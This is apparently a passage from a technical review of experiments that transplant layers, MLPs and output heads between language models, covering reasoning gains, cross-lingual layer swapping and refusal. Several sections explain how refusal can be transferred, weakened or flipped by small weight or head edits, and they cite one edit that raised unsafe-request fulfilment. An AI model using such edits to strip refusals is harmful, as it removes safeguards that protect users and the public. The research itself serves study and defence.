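Shao and Wu also disabled one kind of matrix at a time in layers 5 to 30 of the 64 layers in Qwen2.5-32B. They set the weights to zero or to random numbers, then checked whether the model could still hold a conversation. It wrote nonsense after losing Q, K or any of the three MLP matrices. It still replied sensibly without the output projection O. Without V, it replied sensibly when the weights were zero and irrelevantly when they were random. Shao and Wu conjecture that the output projection is mainly responsible for reasoning and the other parts for conversation.

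The formulas at the start of this report suggest a simpler explanation for the tests that set weights to zero:

| Matrix set to zero | Effect on the block | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| V or O | The attention part adds nothing | Sensible |
| Q or K | All relevance scores are equal, so attention blends every earlier token indiscriminately | Nonsense |
| G, U or D | The MLP adds nothing | Nonsense |

The seven tests therefore amount to only three different interventions. They show that the model works better without attention in those layers than with indiscriminate attention. They can't separate the role of O from that of V, because removing either has the same effect. The published results come from a single conversation, although Shao and Wu saw similar patterns in others. Shao and Wu did not test whether the damaged models could still reason.

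### Copying a run of layers

Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, provide stronger evidence that transplants can improve reasoning. They used six sets of models from the Ministral, Qwen and Llama families, each containing a pretrained model, an instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model. The models had 3 to 14 billion weights. They copied one block of consecutive layers from the reasoning model into the instruction-tuned one, without further training.

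To choose the layers, they ran the pretrained and reasoning models on 87 problems from MATH-500. They measured how similar each layer's internal values were to those of every other layer, and summarised the result as one coordinate per layer. They then picked a run of layers, 15% to 35% of the total, whose coordinates differed most between the two models.

The average score rose by 3.2 points on the 87 problems, 4.2 on AIME 2024 and 5.1 on AIME 2025. The 95% confidence intervals all exclude zero, but they come from three repeated runs on the same six models. They reflect random variation in the answers, not uncertainty about whether the method would work on another model. Two of the six models did slightly worse on AIME 2024. On the other 413 MATH-500 problems, five models gained between 0.7 and 3.6 points and one lost a point.

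These small gains are more convincing because Lee and colleagues also copied runs of the same length that didn't overlap the chosen one, and these control transplants lowered accuracy on average.

| Copied layers | Solved problems that stayed solved | Unsolved problems newly solved |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen run | 91.9% | 18.1% |
| Runs elsewhere | 82.2% | 10.0% |

Even a badly placed transplant solves some new problems, so a few impressive examples prove little.

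The amount of weight change did not predict which layers were useful. Its correlation with the coordinate differences was about zero, and in all 18 comparisons, runs of layers selected for large weight changes did worse than the run Lee and colleagues chose. This weakens Shao and Wu's argument that the output projection matters because it changed so much, although Lee and colleagues compared whole layers rather than types of matrix.

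The paper's own selection method is also fragile. When the layers were chosen using AIME problems instead, the chosen run of layers beat the average of three random runs in only three of six models on AIME 2024 and one of six on AIME 2025.

### Layer swapping between languages

Transplants have worked more consistently for mathematics in languages other than English. *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues, 2025) addressed the lack of mathematical training data in languages such as Swahili and Telugu. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on English mathematics problems and another on general instructions in the target language.

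Training on mathematics and training on a language changed different layers. The mathematics expert kept its gains when the researchers restored its first five and last two layers to their original values. Earlier work had found that these outer layers do much of the conversion between other languages and the model's internal representations. The researchers therefore kept the mathematics expert's middle layers and replaced its outermost layers with those of the language expert.

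Of the 32 layers, the best settings took three to five from the bottom and up to two from the top. Averaging the two experts' embeddings and output layers worked best. Also averaging the layers next to each boundary brought no significant benefit.

The table shows average accuracy on MGSM, a translated set of school mathematics problems. The figures for the merged models are averages over nine pairs of experts.

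| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Language expert | Mathematics expert | Weight average | Layer swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8% | 24.7% | 29.5% | 29.3% | 32.4% |
| Telugu | 12.0% | 20.0% | 20.1% | 20.9% | 22.7% |
| Bengali | 29.2% | 33.5% | 38.3% | 36.8% | 37.1% |
| Japanese | 33.6% | 35.9% | 42.7% | 38.7% | 38.5% |

Layer swapping beat both experts in Swahili and Telugu but did worse than the mathematics expert in Bengali and Japanese. Choosing the best settings for each language raised Bengali to 38.7%, just above the mathematics expert, and Japanese to 40.1%, still below it. For Swahili, TIES reached only 29.5%, while training one model on both datasets reached 32.1%, about the same as swapping. The Swahili swaps scored slightly lower in English than the mathematics expert, averaging 64.7% compared with 66.2%.

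A follow-up, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs* (Bandarkar and Peng, 2025), tested four models on Bengali, Swahili and Telugu and found smaller gains. Average accuracy was 19.0% before fine-tuning, 20.4% after training on mixed data and 21.5% after layer swapping.

Bandarkar and colleagues fine-tuned their experts only briefly, on 30,000 to 40,000 examples, and warned that layers from experts with longer training might no longer fit together. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* provides some evidence that they still can. Its researchers trained each Qwen3-8B specialist on about 10 billion tokens of long reasoning in one language, then replaced the other specialists' middle layers with those of the English specialist. The table shows average scores over mathematics, science, general knowledge and code.

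| Language | Reasons in that language | After the swap | Trained to reason in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.4% | 74.7% | 75.0% |
| German | 72.6% | 75.2% | 75.7% |
| Spanish | 72.4% | 74.8% | 74.3% |
| Chinese | 70.8% | 71.6% | 73.9% |
| Swahili | 67.0% | 69.1% | 70.5% |

The swapped models still reasoned in the intended language. Training in different languages had changed the middle layers in similar ways and the outer layers in different ways, which probably explains why the middle layers were interchangeable.

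### Transplanting refusal

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from two safety-trained models into related models without that training. They copied from RealSafe-R1-7B into DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and from a safety-tuned Llama model into Llama 3.1 8B. The second pair may differ by more than safety training, because the safety-tuned model started from the instruction-tuned version of Llama.

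Each test used up to 30 harmful requests that the source refused and the target fulfilled. Harmless requests, chosen in a similar way, were used to measure over-refusal. The table shows how many requests each recombined model refused.

| Pair and copied part | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, attention | 5 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Qwen, MLPs | 19 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
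| Llama, attention | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 5 |
| Llama, MLPs | 21 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 0 of 5 |

Copying the MLPs restored far more refusals than copying the attention parts, but in the Qwen pair it also brought over-refusal. A larger test of that pair, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, gave the same pattern. The model with copied MLPs refused 61 harmful and 33 harmless requests, while the one with copied attention parts refused 8 harmful and 2 harmless. Because of how the researchers chose the requests, the 33% is closer to the share of the source model's over-refusals that the transplant carried over, and is not the rate at which the model would refuse ordinary requests.

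Zong and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on the MLPs. But the MLPs in the Qwen models contain about seven times as many weights as the attention parts, so the MLP transplant was much larger. When the transplants are about the same size, their effects differ little. Four layers of MLPs have about as many weights as the attention parts of all 28 layers, roughly 0.8 billion. In the 100-request test, copying a block of four MLP layers restored between 4 and 13 refusals, depending on the block, and copying all the attention parts restored 8.

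The evidence about which depth matters most is mixed. Among blocks of four MLP layers, layers 8 to 11 did best or tied for best in every test of the Qwen pair. When the researchers built up a transplant by repeatedly adding the block that helped most, they chose this one first for both pairs on all three tests. In the Llama pair, however, it restored only two, zero and one refusals out of 30. In the 100-request test it restored 13, barely more than the 11 from layers 20 to 23. Layers 8 to 11 are in the first half of the Qwen network, but copying that entire half restored only 24 refusals, while copying the second half restored 44.

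Small counts are hard to interpret because the models' outputs were partly random. An unmodified target that fulfilled a request during selection might refuse it on a second attempt. Zong and colleagues do not report rerunning the unmodified models on the selected requests, so where a block is credited with one or two refusals, some may be due to chance.

Adding more safety-trained blocks sometimes reduced refusal of harmful requests. With six of the seven MLP blocks, the Qwen model refused 24 of 30 harmful TwinPrompt requests and 9 of 30 harmless ones. With all seven, it refused fewer harmful requests (19) and more harmless ones (11). Part of such a drop in harmful refusals could come from the search, because the researchers picked the best of several noisy results at each earlier step but had only one block left to add at the end. In the larger test, the drop was only from 64 to 61.

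The Llama pair gives clearer evidence that blocks interact. Its eight MLP blocks transferred much of the refusal behaviour when copied together, but no single block transferred a usable share. On TwinPrompt, copying the blocks one at a time restored a total of 3 refusals, while copying them together restored 21. On AdvBench, the figures were 1 and 17.

### Why transfer does not reveal location

A successful transplant shows that a part is enough to produce a behaviour in a particular target model, but that model may already have most of what the behaviour requires. For instance, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B could solve several AIME problems with the right prompt, so a transplant might only have to trigger an existing ability. Similarly, a model that fulfils harmful requests may still represent them as harmful, and the new MLPs may only change how it responds.

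A failed transplant also doesn't prove that a part lacks the behaviour. Q and K affect the output only through the match between them, and the V and O example showed that copying just one of two matching parts can do damage even when both parent models behave identically. The Llama blocks that had almost no effect alone may have depended on each other in the same way.

A model may also have more than one route to the same behaviour. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) describes a method that switches on fine-tuned weights for selected components and tokens while a model processes a sentence. It distinguishes two routes by which a model can produce a newly learned fact. In "enrichment", the model adds information while reading the name of a person or thing, and in "recall", it retrieves the information just before the answer. If either route can work alone, successfully transplanting one doesn't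 rule out the other.

The layers where a fact seems to be stored are also a poor guide to where to edit it. Causal tracing is used to look for those layers by damaging a model's internal values and restoring them one place at a time. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared the layers identified by causal tracing with the ones where edits to the fact worked best, and found surprising differences.

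Training layers that will later be discarded can apparently help the remaining layers learn better. Bandarkar and Peng froze the layers they planned to replace, so that each expert learned only in the layers they would keep. After swapping, these models averaged 20.4%, compared with 21.5% when all layers were trained.

A stronger test of where a behaviour is located copies the part from the source model into the target to see whether the behaviour appears, then puts the target's version into the source to see whether it disappears. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) did this with blocks of layers from a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version, on six tests including mathematics, code and toxic language. Most of the changes were marginal, which gave little reason to attribute the effects of fine-tuning to any one block.

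## What replacing the output head does to the choice of words

Replacing the output head has a narrower effect than the transplants in the previous section, which changed the hidden states that later layers received. No layer comes after the output head, so if the text and the input embeddings stay the same, every hidden state stays the same and only the scores of the possible next tokens change. A new head can influence the rest of an answer only by changing which token is added to the text, because the model then continues from that text.

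### When the top token changes

Write W for the output head, with one row per token, and h for the final hidden state after the last normalisation layer. The logits are

z = Wh

so each token's logit is the dot product of its row with h. A new head W′ changes the logits by

z′ − z = (W′ − W)h

Part of this change may have no effect. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so adding the same vector to every row leaves all the probabilities as they were. For a token b to overtake the top token a, b's logit must gain on a's by more than a's lead:

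(z′_b − z_b) − (z′_a − z_a) > z_a − z_b

The top token has its smallest lead, often called the margin, over the runner-up. It therefore stays on top unless another token gains on it by more than this margin.

A model with two tokens and a hidden state of two numbers shows how little it can take. Suppose that a harmful request produces h = (2, 1), and that the answer can begin with "Sure" or "Sorry":

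| Token | Row | Logit for h = (2, 1) | Logit for h = (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | (1.0, 0.2) | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| "Sorry", old row | (0.9, 0.5) | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| "Sorry", new row | (0.8, 0.5) | 2.1 | 1.8 |

The old and new rows for "Sorry" have a cosine similarity of about 0.999, yet the first word changes from "Sorry" to "Sure" when h = (2, 1). When h = (1, 2), "Sorry" stays first because its lead was larger. A new row of (0.85, 0.6) would be less similar to the old one (cosine 0.994) but would still score exactly 2.3 for h = (2, 1). The similarity of two heads is therefore a poor guide to their behaviour, because changing a row affects a word's score only to the extent that the change points along the hidden states the model produces.

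The effect of the flip also depends on how the software chooses tokens. If it always picks the most probable token, every answer to this request now starts with "Sure". If it samples from the probabilities, the chance of "Sorry" falls only from 52.5% to 47.5%.

The example shows that a tiny change can flip a word, but it doesn't show how often that happens, because its lead of 0.1 was chosen to be small. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) replaced the heads of Qwen3.5 models with close approximations. The top token stayed the same at 82% to 84% of positions in ordinary text, but at 97% or more of the positions where it had led the next token by at least 2.

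### Rescaling and temperature

If the new head is the old one multiplied by a positive number c, every logit is also multiplied by c. This is the same as dividing the logits by a temperature of T = 1/c. Doubling the head is therefore equivalent to a temperature of 0.5. In the example, it would raise the old lead from 0.1 to 0.2 and the probability of "Sorry" from 52.5% to 55.0%.

Rescaling all rows of the output head by the same amount acts like a change of temperature. The top token stays the same, but calibration and the variety of sampled answers change. Rescaling the rows by different amounts can also change the ranking of tokens.

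Some models process the logits further after the head. The two Gemma-4 models that He and colleagues studied replace each logit z with 30 tanh(z/30), which keeps it between −30 and 30. Logits of 30 and 20 become about 22.8 and 17.5, so a lead of 10 shrinks to 5.4. The tokens keep their order, but their probabilities become less extreme. This step is in the model's code, not the head's weight matrix, so copying a Gemma-4 head into a model without the step would produce more confident predictions than the head gave in its original model.

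### Small changes over a long answer

A reasoning model gives a new head thousands of chances to change something. If each token changes independently with probability p, the chance of at least one change in n tokens is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1/1,000, a 100-token answer has a 10% chance of containing at least one change, and a 5,000-token answer has a 99% chance. Some of the reasoning models described earlier wrote answers much longer than 5,000 tokens.

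Many changes are harmless, such as "so" in place of "therefore", and a reasoning model sometimes notices and corrects a real mistake. If only one change in 50 ruined the answer, the chance of a ruined 5,000-token answer would be about 10%. Treating the changes as independent is also a simplification, because they are more likely where the top token's lead is small, such as when the model could reasonably start on either of two methods. After the first change, the old and new models continue different texts, so later differences between them no longer come from the head alone.

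### Embeddings tied to the head

The calculations so far assume that the head is a separate matrix. In models that tie the head to the input embeddings, such as the smaller Qwen3 models, replacing the shared matrix also changes every token's input vector to the first block. This changes all the hidden states, so the replacement affects more than the choice of words.

The two roles can also need different scales. According to *Are All Models Multimodal?*, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 multiply each embedding by the square root of the number of entries in the hidden state, about 50 for Gemma-3-4B-IT. Qwen models use their embeddings as stored. The average length of a token's input vector ranged from 1.03 in a small Qwen2.5 model to 80.7 in a small Gemma 2 model.

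This can happen even when the two models' shapes match. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B-IT both have hidden states of 2,560 numbers, but the corresponding rows of their embedding tables are unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of about zero. Copying Qwen's rows directly into Gemma's input table reduced accuracy on PIQA to chance, even after the researchers corrected the rows' length.

Software can tie or separate the matrices without the user noticing. In fairseq2, a toolkit for training models, a true-or-false configuration setting decides whether they are tied. If someone adds a separate head but leaves the setting on "true", the program still uses one matrix for both roles.

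Adding tokens can also separate a model's embeddings from its output head. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Bus-Conditioned Zero-Shot Trajectory Generation via Task Arithmetic*, found that the fine-tuning library Unsloth did this automatically when they added tokens for city locations to language models. Each new token then had two independent rows, one in the embeddings and one in the head, so a merge or transplant that handled only one of them would be incomplete.

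### The final normalisation layer

Write n for the final hidden state after the last normalisation layer has rescaled it, and g for the learned weights by which that layer then multiplies its entries. A token with row w then has the logit

w₁g₁n₁ + w₂g₂n₂ + …

The model uses each entry in a row of the output head only as a product with the corresponding normalisation weight, so training fits the two together. Moving the head to a new model without its normalisation layer will pair those entries with different weights.

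In the earlier example, h = (2, 1) could come from n = (1, 1) and g = (2, 1). If the original head is moved to a model with g = (2, 0.6), the hidden state becomes (2, 0.6). "Sure" then scores 2.12 and "Sorry" 2.10, so the first word changes to "Sure" even though the head is unchanged.

Copying the final normalisation layer along with the head avoids this mismatch. Another way is to keep the target's layer and multiply each column of the new head by g′/g, where g′ and g are the source's and target's normalisation weights for that column. Both methods give the same logits if no g is zero and the head isn't tied to the input embeddings. Neither helps if the two models' hidden states differ for other reasons.

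### Different vocabularies

The rows of an output head have no labels, so the model chooses a row number and the tokenizer, which converts between text and tokens, looks up the text for that number. If row 500 means "yes" in the source and "no" in the target, the recombined model will print "no" where the head scored "yes" highest. It then takes that "no" as input and continues from there. If most rows are out of order, the output is gibberish.

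A difference in size is easier to notice and sometimes harmless. On Hugging Face, yinanxu asked in *several concerns about tokenizer and model embedding* why an early Qwen model had 151,936 embedding rows for only 151,851 tokens. The reply was that Qwen rounds the number of rows up to a multiple of 128 to speed up computation, leaving 85 rows unused. The default Qwen configuration in fairseq2 has 152,064 rows, 128 more. A direct copy between two such heads fails because their shapes differ, even if all the rows in use match. Trimming the unused rows solves the problem if the remaining rows are in the same order, which needs to be checked first.

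When the vocabularies really differ, the rows have to be matched by token. Gu, Zhao and colleagues did this in *ReTok* (2024) when they gave existing models a new tokenizer. They kept the old row for any token in both vocabularies. For each new token, they split its text with the old tokenizer and averaged the rows of the resulting pieces. They did this for both the embeddings and the head, then trained those two layers and kept the rest of the model frozen.

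The training is necessary because a row that is the average of several others always produces the average of their logits, which cannot exceed the highest of them. If the pieces remain in the vocabulary, a new token with an averaged row will not be the top choice until training changes its row.

Arcee AI's *mergekit* also matches rows by token when the user specifies a tokenizer for the merge. If a parent lacks a token, the program uses the row from the merge's base model. If the base model lacks the token too, it uses the row from the only parent that has it, or an average if several do. The chosen merging method then combines the rows. Earlier versions of mergekit merged embeddings and heads linearly, whatever the method for the other weights, so the same settings may give different heads in different versions.

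Special tokens, which mark things like the start of a message, are harder to match because model families use different ones for the same purpose. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* presents a way to combine the predictions of models with different tokenizers. Its 2025 version matches the tokens for the start and end of a text automatically, but users must match other special tokens by hand. *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026) studies on-policy distillation, in which one model learns from its own answers as another model scores them. It warns that copying token numbers between families can misplace the boundaries between speakers or make a cut-off answer look complete.

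### Why a recombined model may not stop

A chat model ends its answer with an end-of-turn token. The software running the model stops generation when the model produces a token on the stop list or the answer reaches a length limit. If the head never ranks a stop token first, the model keeps writing and may invent the user's next message or repeat itself. This can look like damaged reasoning, but the cause may be a single faulty row in the head.

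Pretrained models are a likely source of such rows, because their training data may not have included the chat tokens. The Hugging Face user imone reported in *Llama 3 8B fixed special embedding* that the pretrained Llama 3 8B had only zeros for the end-of-turn token and for the two tokens that enclose the speaker's role. A row of zeros always gives a logit of zero. If the top token has a logit of 15, the end-of-turn token has a probability below e⁻¹⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. An instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B with the pretrained head would therefore almost never end its turn.

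Merging can cause a milder version of the same fault. Averaging a zero row with a trained one halves the trained row, which halves the end-of-turn token's logit for a given hidden state. Mergekit's rules for missing tokens do not apply, because the pretrained model has the token but its row is all zeros. Users can avoid the problem by telling mergekit to use the instruction-tuned parent's row for every model in the merge.

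The zeros can also disrupt further training. At a 2024 AI Engineer conference, a speaker warned that using Llama 3's Instruct chat template (the pattern of special tokens around each message) with the pretrained model can produce invalid gradients. Imone's repair replaces each empty row, in both the embeddings and the head, with the average of the ordinary tokens' rows. That makes fine-tuning safer, but it doesn't teach the model to stop, because an average row's score can't exceed the highest score among the rows it averages.

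New rows can also start out random. Liu, Cao and colleagues found that an Unsloth option meant to build a new token's row from the rows of its pieces used the token's own random row instead. This happened because the library had already added the token to the tokenizer, which no longer split it. Unless the user fixes the random seed, two otherwise identical runs can start from different rows, and the difference carries over into their task vectors. The researchers started new rows from the average of all existing rows instead.

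The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a related problem during training. The embeddings of the models' chat tokens stayed at random values throughout pretraining. The smaller model remained stable when training on these tokens began, but the larger one did not. The developers reset each token's embedding to the average of the embeddings of its pieces, then trained only the embeddings and head for 100 steps before continuing.

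A model can also end its answer with a token that the software does not treat as a stopping signal. In pretraining, Qwen puts an end-of-document token between texts, while its chat format closes each turn with a different token. Qwen's documentation page *Key Concepts* recommends the end-of-turn token as the stopping signal for chat. If the software stops only at that token, a recombined model that produces the end-of-document token instead could write past its intended end. Adding both tokens to the stop list is a simple precaution.

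The chat template also needs to match the head. Mergekit's automatic setting picks the most common template among the parents, which may not be the one that the merged head's special tokens were trained for. According to documentation hosted by Mintlify, when users fine-tune the pretrained Qwen-7B with an adapter, Qwen's scripts also train the embeddings and the head, because the model has to learn the chat tokens. Putting the original head back afterwards would remove part of what the model learned about ending a turn.

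Even when two models share a tokenizer, some rows of either output head may be under-trained. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) describes a search for under-trained tokens, which a model gives a probability below 1% even when the test prompts call for them. GPT-J and Phi-2 reuse GPT-2's tokenizer and had significantly more such tokens than GPT-2, probably because their training data differed more from the text used to build the tokenizer.

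### Heads that do not produce text

People also use "replacing the head" to mean changing the kind of output a transformer produces. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the same transformer can do different jobs with different heads. A classification head gives one score per category, such as "safe" and "unsafe". A reward head gives a single number that rates an answer, and reinforcement learning can then train a model to produce answers that score higher.

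For a hidden state of 3,584 numbers, the three kinds differ enormously in size:

| Head | Scores | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Language, with 152,064 rows | One per token | 545 million |
| Classification, with three categories | Three | 10,752 |
| Reward | One | 3,584 |

Replacing the language head with a classification or reward head stops the model from generating text, because it no longer scores tokens. The new head also needs training, since its outputs are meaningless while its weights are random.

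A language head can classify without being replaced. Subtracting the row for "Sorry" from the row for "Sure" in the earlier example gives (0.1, −0.3). Its dot product with h = (2, 1) is −0.1, which corresponds to a 47.5% probability of "Sure", the same as the full head gives when those are the only two tokens. But the two original rows can't be recovered from their difference, let alone the rows for other tokens, so a classifier with only this row can't generate text. It would need a language head again, and the old one may work poorly if fine-tuning has since changed the hidden states.

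## Experiments on replaced, retrained and edited output heads

No published study seems to have swapped only the output head between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version and then measured reasoning or refusal, so the evidence is indirect. Most of the researchers below changed the input embeddings along with the head, and the only direct comparison of two heads measured how well the model recalled facts.

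### Exchanging pretrained and fine-tuned heads

That comparison comes from *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, the study of how models recall newly learned facts. The researchers fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion weights, mostly on invented film casts. They then gave the models the start of a sentence, such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", and counted the answer as correct if the right name was among the five most probable next tokens.

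The pretrained and fine-tuned heads gave the same pattern of results. Even with the pretrained head, a model recalled the new facts almost as well as the fully fine-tuned model if it used fine-tuned weights for the first actor's name and the last token before the answer. Most of what the models had learned must therefore be in the layers before the head. The fine-tuned head scored higher in one condition, when the model used fine-tuned weights only for the first actor's name.

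This scoring is lenient because a name that drops from first to fifth place still counts as correct. A test that ends after one token also provides little evidence about long reasoning.

In *Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer*, Minixhofer, Ponti and Vulić (2024) replaced the embeddings of Mistral-7B-Instruct with those of the pretrained Mistral 7B. The model's score on MT-Bench, in which another language model rates complete answers from 1 to 10, rose from 7.33 to 7.48. The paper uses "embeddings" for both the input table and the output head, which are separate matrices in Mistral, so the researchers apparently replaced both. Corresponding rows in the two models had an average cosine similarity of 0.986 across both matrices.

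A gain of 0.15 from a single judge, with no error bars, could easily be noise. It is safer to conclude that the replacement did no visible harm to this model. But MT-Bench doesn't measure refusal, and the result may not hold for other models, such as Llama 3, whose pretrained rows for chat tokens are empty.

Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026), in *DKL*, made the opposite exchange. To teach an instruction-tuned model the contents of new documents, they trained an adapter on the pretrained model and then added it to the instruction-tuned one. During training, they gave the pretrained model the instruction-tuned model's embeddings, and also its head if that was a separate matrix, so that the adapter trained with the same embeddings and head it would later be used with.

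The table shows how Mistral-7B-Instruct with the finished adapter answered questions about a technical manual. The researchers also tried swapping only the rows that differed most between the two models.

| Rows exchanged during training | From memory | With retrieved passages | When retrieval failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 84.6% | 73.1% |
| All | 73.8% | 86.6% | 79.3% |
| The 50 that differ most | 74.1% | 87.2% | 77.8% |
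| All except those 50 | 72.5% | 83.4% | 71.9% |

Exchanging 50 rows worked about as well as exchanging all of them, and exchanging the rest brought no benefit. The important differences between these pretrained and instruction-tuned matrices therefore seem to lie in a few tokens, probably including those that mark the chat format. Judging by the percentages, retrieval failed for about 135 questions. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the gap between the first two rows in the table's last column is then only about nine answers.

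The exchange mattered more for Qwen3-0.6B. With it, the model answered 25.4% of the questions from memory, compared with 11.8% without it and 18.4% before any training on the manual. But the finished models all had the instruction-tuned model's own head, and Bhushan and colleagues did not test the exchange without an adapter. Their result is a good reason to check the few rows that differ most before choosing a head, but it doesn't show how a model behaves after a simple swap.

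### Fitting a head to a new vocabulary

A new tokenizer requires a much larger change, because many new tokens have no old row to copy. Minixhofer and colleagues moved the pretrained Mistral 7B to GPT-2's tokenizer for English tests and to the tokenizer of StarCoder, a programming model, for code. They compared two ways of filling the new embeddings and head. FOCUS, an older method, copies the rows of shared tokens and builds every other row as a weighted mixture of them. Their own method trains a small network to predict a new token's rows from how the old tokenizer splits it.

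| Rows | Average of five English tests | MMLU | Python programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tokenizer | 76.9% | 59.6% | 29.3% |
| Copied and mixed (FOCUS) | 55.6% | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Predicted | 73.0% | 53.0% | 18.9% |
| Predicted, then more training | 74.9% | 54.4% | 26.2% |

Copying and mixing rows damaged the model seriously but unevenly. It lost all its ability to write working Python, while its C++ score fell only from 29.9% to 20.1%. The result in the table's last row required training on about 800 million tokens. Moving the instruction-tuned Mistral to GPT-2's tokenizer also lowered its MT-Bench score, from 7.33 to 5.03 with copied and mixed rows and to 6.56 with predicted ones.

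Even a token that exists in both vocabularies may need a new row. Minixhofer and colleagues kept GPT-2's vocabulary and changed only the rule for splitting text into tokens. The model's prediction error rose from 0.930 to 1.005 bits per character with the original rows, but only to 0.964 with predicted rows. Matching rows by token, as mergekit does, is a sensible start but doesn't guarantee a good fit.

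Retraining only the embeddings and the head can repair much of the mismatch. The table shows the scores of three pretrained models before and after Gu and colleagues gave them a new tokenizer and retrained them this way.

| Model | Average of nine tests | Chinese exam (CMMLU) | Programming (HumanEval) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 33.5 → 33.2 | 45.6 → 41.3 | 9.2 → 11.6 | 13.0 → 8.6 |
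| Aquila2-7B | 39.2 → 37.7 | 49.9 → 41.5 | 6.1 → 14.0 | 8.0 → 6.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 56.1 → 55.4 | 50.7 → 46.4 | 26.2 → 29.3 | 50.0 → 51.4 |

The average scores barely changed, but Chinese scores fell by four to eight points and programming scores rose by two to eight. Gu and colleagues suggest that the training data caused both changes, because it contained a lot of code and relatively little Chinese. These figures come from single runs, and none of the tests measured refusal. The results show that frozen layers can work well with a new head after both outer matrices have been trained substantially. A head copied from another model has not been trained with its new layers.

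### Training the head without the layers before it

If reasoning depended mainly on the head, training the head on examples of reasoning should make a model reason better. Shao and Wu came close to testing this with two Qwen2.5 Instruct models. They trained the embeddings, the head and all the normalisation layers on 1,000 worked solutions with everything else frozen, then repeated the training with more parts unfrozen.

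| Trained parts | 32B: MATH-500 | 32B: GPQA | 14B: MATH-500 | 14B: GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 48.5% | 81.0% | 44.9% |
| Embeddings, head and normalisation | 75.6% | 44.4% | 72.2% | 41.4% |
| The same plus output projections | 89.0% | 52.0% | 84.8% | 48.5% |
| All weights | 90.6% | 59.1% | 87.2% | 53.0% |

Training only the first group made both models worse at mathematics. The larger one solved 40 fewer of the 500 MATH problems and the smaller one 44 fewer, drops too large to attribute to chance. On GPQA, each model answered only seven or eight fewer questions correctly. On the 30 AIME problems, the larger model went from five correct to six, and the smaller one stayed at four.

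One possible explanation is that the embeddings and head learned the wording of long solutions while the frozen layers could not do the calculations behind them. Shao and Wu also report that training failed to converge when they froze the embeddings and head. Those parts may therefore have to adapt during reasoning training, although adapting them alone is not enough.

This experiment does not isolate the head either, because the new embeddings change the input to every layer and the normalisation layers changed throughout the network. A head that has learned to compensate for frozen layers may also differ greatly from the head of a finished reasoning model. Still, the result does not support the idea that copying a head alone could transfer reasoning.

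### Changing refusals through the head

A small change at the head can alter refusals if it points in the right direction. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HeadEdit*, start with pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts, for example an answer and a refusal for a harmless request. Their method then works as follows:

1. Run the model on both answers in each pair and subtract the final hidden state for the good answer from the one for the bad answer.
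2. Find up to eight directions along which these differences vary most. These are the columns of a matrix V.
3. When the model is about to produce the first token of a new answer, weaken, remove or reverse the part of its hidden state h that lies along those directions.

The edited hidden state and its logits are

h′ = h − αVVᵀh

Wh′ = W(I − αVVᵀ)h

where W is the head and α sets the strength. The second line shows that editing the hidden state is equivalent to replacing W with W(I − αVVᵀ) for one token. All later tokens use the normal head.

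In the earlier example with "Sure" and "Sorry", the original head scored "Sure" at 2.2 and "Sorry" at 2.3 for h = (2, 1). If V selects the second number and α is 1, the hidden state becomes (2, 0) and the scores become 2.0 and 1.8, so the answer now starts with "Sure". Setting the second column of the head to zero would give the same scores.

He, Zhao and colleagues tested this on over-refusal in three small models. They chose settings that did not weaken refusal of unsafe requests on a separate set of prompts. They then applied the same edit, unadjusted, to copies that had since received preference training through an adapter. The table shows rates before and after the edit. For the original models, the unsafe rates after the edit are calculated from the reported accuracies.

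| Model | Original: harmless requests answered | Original: unsafe requests fulfilled | Preference-tuned: harmless requests answered | Preference-tuned: unsafe requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.3% → 72.2% | 29.5% → 30% | 67.9% → 71.0% | 25.0% → 38.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.4% → 69.5% | 27.3% → 27% | 84.7% → 78.6% | 34.1% → 31.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90.8% → 93.1% | 31.8% → 32% | 99.5% → 100% | 58.5% → 51.7% |

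The edit reduced over-refusal on the original models without noticeably increasing harmful compliance, but its effects on the preference-tuned copies were unpredictable. After the edit, the tuned Qwen model fulfilled 38.6% of unsafe requests, up from 25.0%, and the tuned Gemma model refused more harmless ones. The tuned Llama figures call for caution because they don't match the accuracy reported for the same model. The adapter had altered only the layers before the head. A head change that suits one version of a model can therefore make a closely related version less safe, and replacing the head carries the same risk.

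Most changes to the logits have less effect. When the researchers edited random directions, scaling the edits to change the logits by the same amount, the models' behaviour hardly changed. In another test on Qwen3-4B, they used a standard steering method to edit the last block's output at the final prompt position. This changed the logits for every prompt but none of the written answers. Replacing a head might likewise have no noticeable effect unless the new head differs from the old one in a direction that matters for refusal.

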